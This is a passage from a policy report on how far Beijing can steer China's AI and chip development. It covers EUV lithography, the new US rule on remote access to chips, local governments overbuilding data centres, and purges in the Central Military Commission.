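5. **Prototype:** By late 2025 a machine in Shenzhen could produce EUV light. It had still made no chips in August 2026, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.
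6. **Production:** The official goal is 2028. People close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

Only the older technology has reached customers. In July 2026 a Shanghai company delivered its first five immersion DUV machines, which print through a thin layer of water to make finer patterns. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that State Council-level experts had guided the work. James puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

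This is one of the clearest cases of the state speeding up a technology. Chinese chipmakers would have bought from ASML if they could, and few companies would pay for a decade of research to replace a supplier that might become available again. The state could bring competitors together, keep the work secret and wait years for a product.

The central government could not skip the engineering. In The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University pointed out that Nikon and Canon never mastered EUV, even though they had dominated lithography. EUV machines need extremely precise mirrors, which ASML gets from the German company Zeiss, as well as compatible masks and chemicals. Ahn thought China could demonstrate a single machine but was unlikely to have one fit for mass production within ten years. His forecast may be too pessimistic, since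 ASML's chief executive had also expected China to need "many, many years" to get as far as it already has. But a machine that produces EUV light still needs much more development before it can print millions of chips.

Huawei has also applied for patents on self-aligned quadruple patterning, which could produce advanced chips without EUV machines, according to Fortune (2026). Engineers usually print a pattern once with an older machine, then coat and etch it repeatedly to turn each line into four. The extra steps cost money. An industry official quoted by The Korea Herald said the economics of a similar workaround, printing the same layer several times, "simply don't work". A government that cares more about supply than profit could cover the extra cost, at least for the chips it considers essential.

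### DeepSeek was not on the list

The science ministry began naming "national champions" in AI in 2017, starting with large companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. DeepSeek came later, out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer, and was not selected under any known state plan. According to Carnegie, China's leaders seemed surprised by its success in early 2025.

A company can therefore reach the frontier without the centre picking it. The state may still have contributed to DeepSeek's success, since the company hired mostly from Chinese universities that the government had paid for. The ministry also made at least one good choice in Alibaba, which now makes some of China's best models, though it was already rich enough in 2017 to have done so without the title.

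The state did much more after DeepSeek had succeeded. State companies and local governments rushed to install DeepSeek's models, which spread them faster than ordinary sales would have. Private investors didn't follow, and Carnegie notes that venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025 was almost 50 percent lower than a year earlier.

Some official attention may also have slowed DeepSeek down. Carnegie cites reports that officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, screened investors before they could meet the company's managers and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports. These measures help keep DeepSeek's engineers in China, but they make it harder for the company to raise money and exchange ideas with foreign researchers.

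### What the American rules change

The US government issued a new chip rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It closes a gap in the older controls, which stopped Chinese companies from importing the best Nvidia chips but let them rent the same chips in other countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), chips now need a US licence if they are going to a data centre that will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Linked data centres count as one. Centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

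The limit is far too low for training a leading model. The largest Chinese models so far have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If each H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them would need:

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (750 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.7 × 10⁷ seconds

That is about two years, whereas 10,000 of the same chips could finish in two months. A Chinese company can still use a small foreign cluster for experiments or to serve customers.

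Rented foreign computing could make up a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026, according to an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The share is probably higher for some start-ups. According to the Reuters report in The Business Times, Moonshot prefers foreign providers and expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses them completely. The report's source said that computing available in China couldn't make up for the loss. Moonshot has since looked for capacity in Europe, but the new limit applies there too.

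Z.AI's delay is weaker evidence about chips, since the company had already fallen behind on its 3-trillion-parameter model before the new rule. This was partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at stopping distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The new rule could now push the release into 2027.

### What an order can fix

Beijing can remove some of these obstacles quickly, including a few that it created itself.

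| Obstacle | Can an order from the top remove it? |
|---|---|
| Slow approval of a new model or data centre | Yes, probably within weeks |
| Beijing's own limits on buying Nvidia chips | Yes, but the seller still needs a US licence |
| Lack of money | Mostly, for the projects it chooses |
| Chips in the wrong company's hands | Yes, but one company loses what another gains |
| Software written for a different chip | Partly, over several years |
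| Too few advanced Chinese chips | Not soon |
| US limits on foreign data centres | No, though Beijing can negotiate |
| American defences against distillation | No |

The fastest source of new chips might be Nvidia's H200. Washington used to refuse almost all sales of it to China, but in January 2026 it began to consider each one separately under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Beijing then restricted the purchases. If Xi decided that Moonshot's next model mattered more than Huawei's sales, officials could drop those restrictions in a day, and Moonshot could order the chips as soon as Washington approved the sale.

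Beijing could also order Alibaba to lend Moonshot part of a computing cluster. That would speed up Moonshot but slow down Alibaba, and China would have no more chips than before.

Software problems take longer to fix. Engineers have built most AI tools around Nvidia's chips, and each Chinese brand works differently. MIIT's research academy, CAICT, considers the cost of moving models between chips a major obstacle, according to Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026). The newspaper also reported that more than ten Chinese chipmakers supported a new SenseTime model on the day it was released. This is progress, but the model's name suggests it has only 9 billion parameters, and running a small model is much easier than training one with trillions.

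### Does Beijing want human-level AI?

Specialists disagree about whether China's leaders are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) or mainly want ordinary AI in factories, hospitals and offices. The answer affects which policies matter most, because AGI would probably require a few enormous training runs, while wide adoption needs cheap models and many modest data centres.

Johnson makes the fullest case for AGI's importance to Beijing in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025). He traces the idea from the 2017 national plan, which called for AI that generalises well, to Xi's 2018 appeal to scientists to enter AI's "uncharted zones". In 2020 the science and education ministries backed a new general AI institute in Beijing. The city's government promised in 2023 to explore "new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai started its own programme in 2025. Johnson argues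 that the leadership treats adoption and frontier research as parts of the same strategy.

Much of Johnson's evidence depends on the Chinese word *tongyong*, which can mean "general" in the sense of AGI or simply "general-purpose". When MIIT told officials in June 2025 to plan for both *tongyong* and industry-specific models, it almost certainly meant general-purpose ones. The best evidence from the top leadership is also ambiguous. A Politburo meeting in April 2023 called for attention to *tongyong* AI, but ChatGPT had appeared five months earlier, so the members may have been thinking of chatbots. Johnson also quotes Alibaba's chief executive calling AGI a certainty, which is weak evidence of the party's ambitions.

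The argument that the government is prioritizing adoption rests more on what it has done. The main numerical targets in AI Plus measure use, and none requires a model to reach a particular ability. Carnegie concluded in 2025 that China had returned to spreading AI through the "real economy". The chip restrictions are stronger evidence, because a government that expected AGI within a few years and wanted to get there first would be unlikely to tell its best laboratories not to buy Nvidia's chips. A government seeking AGI might still restrict purchases if it thought AGI was further away and feared depending on American suppliers in the meantime.

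Officials often ask for both advanced technology and practical tools. In August 2026 MIIT's vice-minister, Xin Guobin, promised support for advanced training chips and brain-inspired AI, as well as "lightweight, low-cost" tools for businesses, according to Global Times' *China to accelerate 6G super-high-speed mobile technology R&D*.

Johnson is probably right that the leadership doesn't see a choice between the two. But adoption and chip self-sufficiency have so far received clearer targets and more public money, while companies have done most of the work on frontier models. The strongest evidence of a change would be a central order giving one laboratory a large share of the country's best chips and a deadline for matching human abilities.

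Such an order could already exist in secret. The Shenzhen lithography machine became public only about six years into the chip drive. An AGI project would be harder to hide, because it would take tens of thousands of advanced chips from a supply that Moonshot and its competitors already find too small.

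## Local governments and the centre's hold over them

Provinces and cities supply much of the money, land and electricity for China's AI boom, and they often build more than the centre wants. The central government can ruin any local leader's career, but it has been much slower to stop hundreds of them from overbuilding at once.

### Why cities want AI

Local leaders want promotion, and a new AI park is easy to show to a superior. In a 2005 study of provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995, Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found that those whose provinces grew faster won promotion more often. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found in 2012, however, that growth did little for an official's rank in the Central Committee and that connections mattered more. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan may have reconciled the two results in 2018 by finding that economic performance helped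 county officials much more than provincial ones.

If they are right, competition for projects should be fiercest among the lowest levels of government, and it seems to be. Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*, described towns and counties winning new data centres from major cities. In Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, officials announced a 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) computing park on a barren island. Jiashan, a little-known county next to Shanghai, has opened the first half of a 5 billion yuan data centre.

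Cities also need income. Land sales brought local governments about 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 but only 4.9 trillion in 2024, after the property market collapsed. Local governments keep half of value-added tax and 40 percent of most corporate income tax, so a successful AI company is worth a lot to the city that hosts it. A data centre is worth less because it needs few staff once running. Researchers cited in The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026) thought data centres brought limited economic benefits to Guizhou, a poor and heavily indebted province that is still building them.

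The party's own press blames local vanity for the rush into AI. In September 2026 the Economic Daily complained that some places measured political achievement by how quickly they launched AI projects, and that they copied their neighbours, UDN reported. But analysts cited by Chinascope traced the rush to the central government's calls for investment. Ling Chen of Johns Hopkins University said in CNA's *China is betting on bigger tech hubs for growth* that every national wave produces similar local ones. The centre had told everyone that AI mattered but had not said which places should stay out of it.

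### Funds, vouchers and cheap power

The main tools are investment funds, which buy stakes in companies, and vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for computing. The table gives examples from five cities. Most of the sums are announced maximums, so actual spending may be lower.

| City | Funds and stakes | Other help |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | AI fund of 10 billion yuan, set up in 2023 | Shared computing and training data, promised in 2023 |
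| Shanghai | AI fund of 22.5 billion yuan, set up in 2024 | 600 million yuan in computing vouchers, announced in 2025 |
| Shenzhen | AI and robotics fund of 10 billion yuan, announced in 2025 | Up to 500 million yuan a year in vouchers for training models |
| Hangzhou | City-owned investors joined a 1 billion yuan funding round for Z.AI in 2025 | Up to 250 million yuan a year in computing vouchers |
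| Hefei | Led a 7 billion yuan investment in the electric-car maker NIO in 2020 | Up to $1.4 million for firms working with AI agents, offered in 2026 |

In Shenzhen, city vouchers can cover up to 60 percent of a start-up's bill for rented computing. The money goes to the data centre, so vouchers also support centres that can't find enough customers at full price. But Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust* reported that some centres gave local firms free vouchers and were still underused.

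Inland cities compete on electricity prices. In Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, power costs about 0.32 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, half to two-thirds of the price in large eastern cities, an Alibaba manager said in a report carried by UDN. But electricity makes up only about 5 percent of a large AI data centre's total cost over three years, according to an estimate cited in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, a ChinaTalk article by Irene and Nick. Halving the price would save about 2.5 percent, and a company could easily lose that much through slow repairs in a place with few specialists.

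Some cities also offer looser rules. A 2022 Shenzhen regulation lets companies try out low-risk AI products that have no national standard yet, provided the products meet international standards. A Shanghai regulation adopted the same year lets officials waive penalties for minor violations. Neither city can exempt chatbots from the CAC's filing process, so the looser rules matter more for robots and driverless cars than for frontier models.

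### What the money bought

Hefei is the usual example of success. NIO was close to running out of money when the city invested, and Hefei profited after the company recovered. In 2016 the city helped found CXMT, now China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers. Ulanqab had attracted 89 data centre projects by June 2026, with more than 500 billion yuan in planned investment, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *习近平考察中国AI算力重镇乌兰察布*. Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek were among the companies involved.

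Wuhan fared much worse with Hongxin Semiconductor (HSMC). The company started in 2017 and promised to invest 128 billion yuan in making advanced chips. A district government owned 10 percent, and the private founders who controlled the rest had no record in chipmaking. HSMC hired a former senior executive of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and bought a lithography machine from ASML, which it soon pledged as security for a bank loan. By mid-2020 it had run short of money. The district took it over that November, and in early 2021 the company, which had never sold a chip, told its staff to leave.

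The local officials in Wuhan probably couldn't tell a serious chipmaker from a convincing imitation. The NDRC responded in October 2020 by announcing that whoever supported such a project would be held responsible. Similar mistakes followed with data centres. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* counted more than 500 projects announced in 2023 and 2024, at least 150 of which were complete by the end of 2024.

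Estimates of how many of these centres stand idle vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Chinese outlets cited by MIT Technology Review claimed in early 2025 that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was unused. A few months later Reuters found rates of use as low as 20 to 30 percent, according to Developing Telecoms. The best official figure is much higher. The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Study Times, the Central Party School's newspaper, put the national occupancy rate at 71.4 percent for the end of June.

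The official figure of 71.4 percent counts racks, the cabinets that hold servers, as occupied even if their servers are idle. Science and Technology Daily described one western centre that had filled fewer than half its racks and used less than 30 percent of the capacity of the servers in them. Less than 15 percent of the centre's designed capacity was therefore in use (0.5 × 0.3), while it cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. One bad centre is weak evidence about the average, but it shows why 71.4 percent probably overstates how much capacity is in use.

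A city can have empty racks and thousands of idle chips while Moonshot looks for computing abroad, because the racks and chips may not suit the latest AI. According to UDN, a typical rack in a cloud data centre uses 10 to 15 kilowatts, while one for AI can need 100, so many older buildings can't supply enough power or cooling. Study Times said that local state companies had also bought chips too weak for the latest models. It blamed a rush to claim land and resources as an "entry ticket" before anyone had checked what customers wanted, 經濟通 reported.

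### What the centre can do about it

The centre has at least five ways to restrain a local government, and each has an obvious weakness.

| Means | What the centre can do | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Promote, move or dismiss provincial leaders | The next leader has the same reasons to build |
| Inspections | Send teams to investigate officials | Teams can examine only a few places closely at a time |
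| Project approval | Refuse permission, land or electricity | Officials can split a project or rename it |
| Audits | Trace spending and hidden debt | The findings often come after the money is gone |
| Credit | Limit bonds and tell state banks to stop lending | Local state companies can borrow off the books |

Local officials have long used the weakness in project approval. In the early 2000s, officials in Jiangsu helped Tieben, a private company, build a huge steelworks by dividing it into 22 smaller projects that they could approve without asking the centre. The State Council stopped the work in 2004 and punished several officials, and police arrested the founder. A data centre would be at least as easy to divide, since a city can call the first building a cloud facility and the second an industrial laboratory.

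The central government began to tighten approval for computing projects before Xi spoke about them in public. Reuters reported in 2025 that the NDRC had since March required new data centres to show an electricity contract and a minimum rate of use. *China to build national cloud service to sell excess computing power* (w.media, 2025) reported that the NDRC was also reviewing data centres nationwide and that the government wanted a state-run cloud service to sell surplus computing power. Malay Mail (2025), which carried the Reuters investigation, reported that local governments had cancelled more than 100 state data centre projects in the 18 months to mid-2025, compared with only 11 in 2023. Many of these governments had presumably realised on their own that the data centres would lose money.

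Selling the surplus computing capacity is harder than building it. By the end of 2025, a national platform was monitoring 1,129 computing facilities and could assign work to 110 exaflops of their capacity, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power*. That was about 7 percent of the country's AI computing.

The centre has made more visible progress on credit. Hidden local debt fell from 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 to 6.5 trillion two years later, according to official figures. But local governments still owe much of this money, because the centre let them replace hidden debt with official bonds. These bonds are cheaper to repay and easier to monitor, and they also leave cities more room to borrow for the next project.

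### Three warnings from Xi

In July 2025 Xi complained to a conference on cities that new projects always involved the same few things, namely AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). He warned provincial leaders again in January 2026 and, according to TechRadar, objected to reckless spending. On a visit to Ulanqab on 16 October 2026, he cautioned against blind competition and projects that ignored local conditions.

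National AI computing capacity grew 177 percent in the year to June 2026, reaching 2,185 exaflops, according to UDN's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%*. It must therefore have been about 790 exaflops just before Xi's first warning in July 2025. The official figure for the end of 2025 was 1,590, so capacity grew by about 800 exaflops in the six months after that warning and by about 600 in the next six. Growth may have slowed slightly after January, but the figures come from different official sources, and the apparent slowdown could be due to different counting methods.

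These totals don't prove that anyone disobeyed. They include the data centres of Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies with plenty of customers, and Xi never asked for less computing overall. In Ulanqab he also told officials to finish the remaining projects on schedule. Three months earlier the NDRC had cited estimates of 4 trillion yuan in new investment in the computing network by 2030, while urging planners to match projects to demand. Shanghai plans to expand its computing capacity from about 120 exaflops in January 2026 to 200 in 2027, which is consistent with Xi's advice because the city has many AI companies.

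A fairer test of Xi's warnings is whether the places with the least reason to build have stopped. CAICT found in 2026 that computing was becoming more concentrated in leading provinces and the official national hubs. Xi wanted this, but a shortage of good chips and customers would have had much the same effect. CAICT also found that only seven provinces had filled more than 75 percent of their racks. Shatian still announced its island a year after Xi first asked his question. So far the warnings have probably persuaded some weak provinces to hold back without changing what ambitious officials think will earn them a promotion.

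A smaller example comes from March 2026, when OpenClaw, a free AI agent that can manage email and book flights, had become a craze in China. Central regulators warned that it could leak personal data, and the authorities told banks and state agencies not to install it on work computers, according to Banker's *Пекин предупреждава банки и агенции да не използват OpenClaw AI* (2026). CNA's *Chinese tech hubs promote OpenClaw AI agent despite security warnings* reported that in the same week, Shenzhen's Longgang district proposed subsidies and financing of up to 10 million yuan for companies building notable OpenClaw applications. The Decoder's *China pushes OpenClaw "one-person companies" with millions in AI agent subsidies* reported that at least seven local governments had such programmes.

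Longgang presented the subsidies as part of the AI Plus campaign, so it was not openly defying anyone. A district in Wuxi that did the same added safeguards for sensitive data. The centre had sent two messages, and local officials followed the one that favoured growth. The enthusiasm had faded by September, according to *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026), but it is unclear whether the warnings had much to do with it.

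The party's most powerful threat is to investigate a local leader. On 24 November 2026 it announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. The notice, published in Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026), cites only suspected severe violations of discipline and law. Chen had promoted AI and semiconductors in the city, according to Business Standard's *Xi probes Shanghai party chief, widening biggest shakeup in decades*. Investors were alarmed, and shares in the Shanghai chip designer Biren fell almost 25 percent the next day.

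No public evidence connects the share sell-off with Study Times's criticism of local computing projects, although both came on the same day, and Shanghai has one of the best cases for building such projects. The investigation may still make other officials more careful about whom they subsidise, at least until they know what Chen is supposed to have done.

### How long restraint took in steel

Steel is a useful comparison because the centre tried for years to stop local governments from building too many mills. In September 2009 the State Council warned of serious overcapacity, when China's mills could make about 660 million tonnes a year and demand was around 500 million. By 2015 capacity had reached about 1.13 billion tonnes, partly because provinces protected their own mills and expected other provinces to close theirs first.

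The centre became much tougher in 2016. It ordered the closure of 100 to 150 million tonnes of capacity within five years, gave provinces their own targets and set aside 100 billion yuan to help laid-off steelworkers and coal miners. After its inspectors found illegal production in Jiangsu and unauthorised expansion in Hebei, the State Council disciplined a vice-governor of each province. China reached the upper target of 150 million tonnes by the end of 2018, two years early.

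| | Steel | AI computing |
|---|---|---|
| Clear warning from the top | 2009 | July 2025 |
| Capacity at about that time | 660 million tonnes | About 790 exaflops |
| Later capacity | 1.13 billion tonnes in 2015 | 2,185 exaflops in June 2026 |
| Increase | 71 percent in about seven years | 177 percent in one year |
| National target for closures | 2016 | None known |

About seven years passed between a warning and compulsory cuts to steel capacity, and the cuts took almost three more years to carry out. Steel output still rose from 804 million tonnes in 2015 to 996 million in 2019, because many of the closed furnaces had been idle and the remaining mills produced more. On the same timetable, the centre would not order AI data centres to close until about 2032.

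Restraint will probably come sooner in computing than it did in steel. An AI chip is out of date within a few years, so an empty data centre loses its value much faster than a steelworks and its owner has less to protect. Closing it would also put dozens of people out of work rather than thousands. But demand for AI computing is growing so quickly that any mayor can claim customers are coming, which was much harder to argue about steel in 2015.

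### Would a city obey an order to slow down?

If the centre quietly told Z.AI to stop training its next frontier model, the order would also affect the cities whose state funds have invested in the company. Z.AI raised money from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu in March 2025 alone, and the city of Beijing's AI fund had already invested. All four cities would like their shares to rise, and Beijing would also like to keep one of its best-known companies ahead of Hangzhou's DeepSeek.

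The cities could not easily keep the training going on their own, because state investors usually hold only minority stakes. But Cheng and Lim found that local governments have some freedom in how they apply central policy. A city could lobby the centre for an exemption, delay passing on instructions or find the company more computing under another name, but it could not order Z.AI's engineers to ignore the CAC. The centre could also bypass the city and call the company, as it reportedly did when it discouraged purchases of Nvidia's chips.

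The closest precedent may be the ban on cryptocurrency mining, the business of running warehouses full of computers to earn digital coins. Many local governments liked the industry because it used spare electricity and paid taxes. In May 2021 the State Council called for a crackdown, and Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang and Sichuan closed large mines within weeks. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of worldwide Bitcoin mining fell from 44 percent in May to zero in July, then rose to 22 percent by September. The July estimate was probably too low, since some miners had hidden their location, but a large part of the industry clearly survived the national ban.

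At least one senior official helped to hide cryptocurrency mining. Xiao Yi, the party secretary of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, gave a mining company subsidies and electricity, and had local departments falsify statistics to conceal how much power it used. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2023 for corruption and abuse of power. His case would frighten most mayors, but it also suggests that a determined city can mislead the centre about a computing facility for several years.

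Frontier AI is easier to supervise than cryptocurrency mining was, because the largest training runs need thousands of advanced chips in well-connected clusters, whereas a miner could move a few machines to a farm with cheap power. If Xi ordered a company by name to stop its largest training run, it would probably do so within days, and its city government would be foolish to interfere. But the company could still learn a lot from smaller experiments while it waited.

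A vague order from the centre to be prudent about frontier AI would probably fail, because each city could decide that it was meant for others, as many did when Xi asked whether every province needed the same industries. Keeping the order quiet would make failure more likely. Inspectors can't easily punish a mayor for ignoring an instruction that isn't officially acknowledged, and the mayor would still have to meet published targets for AI growth.

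## The Central Military Commission and military technology

Xi has more direct power over the armed forces than over the cities, because military rules put one man in charge. He still relies on officers to tell him what a weapon can do, and since 2023 the party has expelled most of the officers who served with him on the Central Military Commission (CMC).

### Command without a vote

The CMC works under the "chairman responsibility system", which puts the chairman in charge of the commission's work. The rule has been in China's state constitution since 1982 and in the party's constitution since 2017. The other members advise him and run parts of the military, but he doesn't need their votes. If Xi had wanted drones in 2022 and all six other members had wanted a new bomber, the military would have bought drones. On the Standing Committee, he would formally have needed three colleagues to agree.

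The rule gave Hu Jintao, who chaired the commission before Xi, little control in practice. Two vice-chairmen, Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou, ran much of the army's daily business, and investigators later accused both of selling promotions. In 2014 the commission added procedures to prevent a repeat. Senior officers must ask the chairman for instructions and report back to him, and staff check whether units have carried out his orders.

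Xi can't study every contract, so he leaves most decisions about equipment to his officers. They can also narrow his options in the decisions he makes himself, for example by offering him two missiles and leaving out a cheaper third.

The party and the state each have a CMC, normally with the same members. The party CMC has the real power, while the legislature formally appoints and dismisses the state CMC's members. An officer can therefore lose his state seat weeks before the party expels him.

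### How the army chooses a weapon

A reorganisation in January 2016 gave the commission 15 departments and offices. Four of them do most of the central work on technology.

| Body | Main work on technology |
|---|---|
| Equipment Development Department | Plans and manages weapons development and buying across the armed forces |
| Science and Technology Commission | Advises on new technology and supports early research |
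| Joint Staff Department | Works out what the forces would need in a war |
| Strategic Planning Office | Fits projects into long-term plans and budgets |

Most of the detailed buying rules are secret, so any account of the process is partly a reconstruction. Suppose the navy wants software that finds ships in satellite images:

1. The navy describes what it needs, and the Joint Staff Department checks the request against its war plans.
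2. The Equipment Development Department decides whether the project belongs in the army's five-year equipment plan. The Science and Technology Commission might first pay a university to test the idea.
3. The navy's own equipment officers can probably approve ordinary software. A new class of submarine would go to the CMC, and the largest programmes also involve the State Council because they need civilian industry.
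4. The buyers choose a supplier, either directly or through a tender.
5. Military testers try the software, and the navy accepts it or sends it back.

Money for military technology comes mainly from the defence budget, which was 1.91 trillion yuan (about $275 billion) in 2026. The legislature approves the total but has no public vote on individual weapons. The government last published a breakdown for 2017, when equipment took 41 percent. The same share of the 2026 budget would be about 780 billion yuan, but the share may well have changed. Some military research probably also gets money from outside the defence budget.

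This spending receives little independent oversight. Transparency International Defence & Security scores China 14 out of 100 for its safeguards against financial corruption in defence and describes procurement as highly secretive.

Xi sets the general direction. In his report to the 2022 party congress, he called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". But no public record shows him choosing a particular military AI system, and he almost certainly doesn't decide on small software contracts.

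### Who sells AI to the army

Tender notices give a partial view of the AI that the army buys. In 2021 CSET found 343 AI-related contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, and estimated that the army spent over $1.6 billion a year on AI. A later CSET study found 2,857 AI-related award notices for 2023 and 2024. The two studies used different methods, so the numbers are poor evidence of growth. Both omit secret contracts, which probably include the most important ones.

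In the later study, nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies outside the traditional defence industry that reported no state ownership. The state arms groups still won many contracts, but a young software company can now sell to the army too.

The army can also use a company's model without buying anything from it. Reuters found a dozen military tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, and in February that year the state arms maker Norinco presented a self-driving military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. DeepSeek couldn't easily have refused, since anyone can download its models. The CAC's release checks don't apply to military use, because they cover services for the public. The army alone therefore decides whether to put a chatbot into a command post.

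### Breaking up the Strategic Support Force

The army created the Strategic Support Force at the end of 2015 to combine its work on space, cyberattacks, electronic warfare and communications. On 19 April 2024 the commission abolished it and divided the work among three smaller forces:

- The Aerospace Force runs military satellites and space operations.
- The Cyberspace Force handles cyber operations.
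- The Information Support Force builds and protects the networks that carry military data.

Xi presented a flag to the Information Support Force that day. The force could become the most important of the three for AI, because a targeting system is of little use if the army's sensors, computers and missile units can't exchange data.

All three answer directly to the CMC. Officials gave no detailed reason for the change. Xi may have wanted closer control, or the old headquarters may have been an unnecessary layer between the commission and those doing the work. The change gave the commission more organisations to supervise shortly before it lost most of its members.

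### Five of seven members gone

China Leadership Monitor, an online journal on Chinese politics, divides Xi's military purges into two waves. By March 2015 an official report had named 31 current or former generals punished in the first. The second began in July 2023 with leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, and the Pentagon has identified 43 officers purged in it. The Rio Times' *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) cites a higher CSIS count of more than 100 since 2022, which seems to include officers who have disappeared from view without an official announcement.

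The second wave removed five of the seven men who made up the commission in 2022.

| Officer | Post | First sign of trouble | Lost his seat | Party expelled him | Plenum confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister | Disappeared, August 2023 | October 2023 | 27 June 2024 | 18 July 2024 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work, including senior appointments | Suspended, November 2024 | June 2025 | 17 October 2025 | 23 October 2025 |
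| He Weidong | Vice-chairman | Disappeared, March 2025 | October 2025 | 17 October 2025 | 23 October 2025 |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice-chairman | Investigation, January 2026 | 28 August 2026 | 21 September 2026 | 29 October 2026 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the joint staff | Investigation, January 2026 | 28 August 2026 | 21 September 2026 | 29 October 2026 |

The dates for Zhang Youxia and Liu are the most certain because official announcements mark each step. CNA's *China removes ex-top general Zhang from Central Military Commission* (2026) reported their dismissal from the state commission. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) then announced that the Politburo had approved their expulsion and that military prosecutors would take over the cases. The October plenum confirmed the expulsions, according to Reuters' *China's Communist Party confirms expulsion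 of 33 officials*.

The plenum did not fill the commission's empty seats, as ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026) noted. Only Xi and Zhang Shengmin remain on it. Zhang joined the Politburo at the plenum. He led the army's anti-corruption body from 2018 until July 2026, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *Xi Jinping refuerza la disciplina en el Partido Comunista de China*. Neither his successor at that body nor the defence minister, Dong Jun, has joined the commission. Deputies are doing the jobs of the joint staff chief and the head of political work, according to HeadTopics' Japanese analysis, *中共軍トップ5人が粛清、指導体制麻痺で空席が相次ぐ*.

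### The equipment system and its suppliers

The purge reached weapons buyers early. In July 2023 the Equipment Development Department publicly asked for tips about procurement corruption dating back to October 2017. Li Shangfu had taken over the department in September 2017 and run it for five years. In December 2023 the legislature expelled nine officers, including two who had held senior posts in the department. When the party expelled Li in 2024, it accused him of giving and taking bribes and of corrupting the equipment sector.

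Investigators also targeted the army's suppliers and the officials who supervise them. HeadTopics counted eight people from state arms makers and 16 from the armed forces among the 34 Central Committee members whom the party punished in October 2026. The Tribune's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens* named former heads of missile, shipbuilding and nuclear companies. The Tribune relied on the Epoch Times, which is hostile to the party, so its claims about Xi's motives deserve caution. The names are easier to trust because readers can check them against the official list.

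Two of the civilians the party expelled had successively managed its effort to bring civilian technology into the army. Jin Zhuanglong, who had also been industry minister, helped to run the office of Xi's military-civil fusion commission, and Lei Fanpei held the same job after him.

### Why did they fall?

There are four main explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is the main cause |
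|---|---|
| Corruption | Investigators follow the money through procurement, promotions and suppliers, whatever an officer's political connections |
| Disloyalty | Charges focus on obedience, and Xi fills important posts with people who watch other officers |
| Factional struggle | One network falls and its rivals take the jobs |
| Poor performance | Removals follow failed weapons or exercises, and more capable commanders take over |

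Corruption explains many of the cases. Weapons contracts create opportunities for large bribes and receive little outside scrutiny, and the purge has hit both buyers and sellers. But corruption doesn't fully explain who fell or when. Zhang Youxia ran the equipment department before Li did, yet the 2023 appeal for tips covered only the period starting just after Zhang left. If investigators had cared only about stolen money, they would have had little reason to exclude his tenure. He may have been too powerful to investigate at the time, or they may have had no evidence against him.

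The case for disloyalty rests mainly on the official accusations. The army's newspaper said in January that Zhang Youxia and Liu had seriously damaged the chairman responsibility system. In September the party accused both men of forming "self-serving cliques", being disloyal and taking bribes. These charges may be true, but the party can add disloyalty to almost any case, since a general who sells promotions also builds a private following. The Wall Street Journal reported in January that Zhang Youxia had been accused of passing nuclear secrets to the United States, but its sources were unnamed and Xinhua's September report mentioned no such accusation.

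The factional explanation looked strongest in October 2025. CNA's *China names new Central Military Commission vice chair* reported that many of the generals expelled that month had served in the Eastern Theater Command or the old Nanjing Military Region, which observers linked to He Weidong and Miao. Some people outside China concluded that Zhang Youxia had defeated them, but three months later Zhang was under investigation himself. The party also expelled Zhong Shaojun, who had worked for Xi since the 2000s, so the purge has hurt Xi's own network too.

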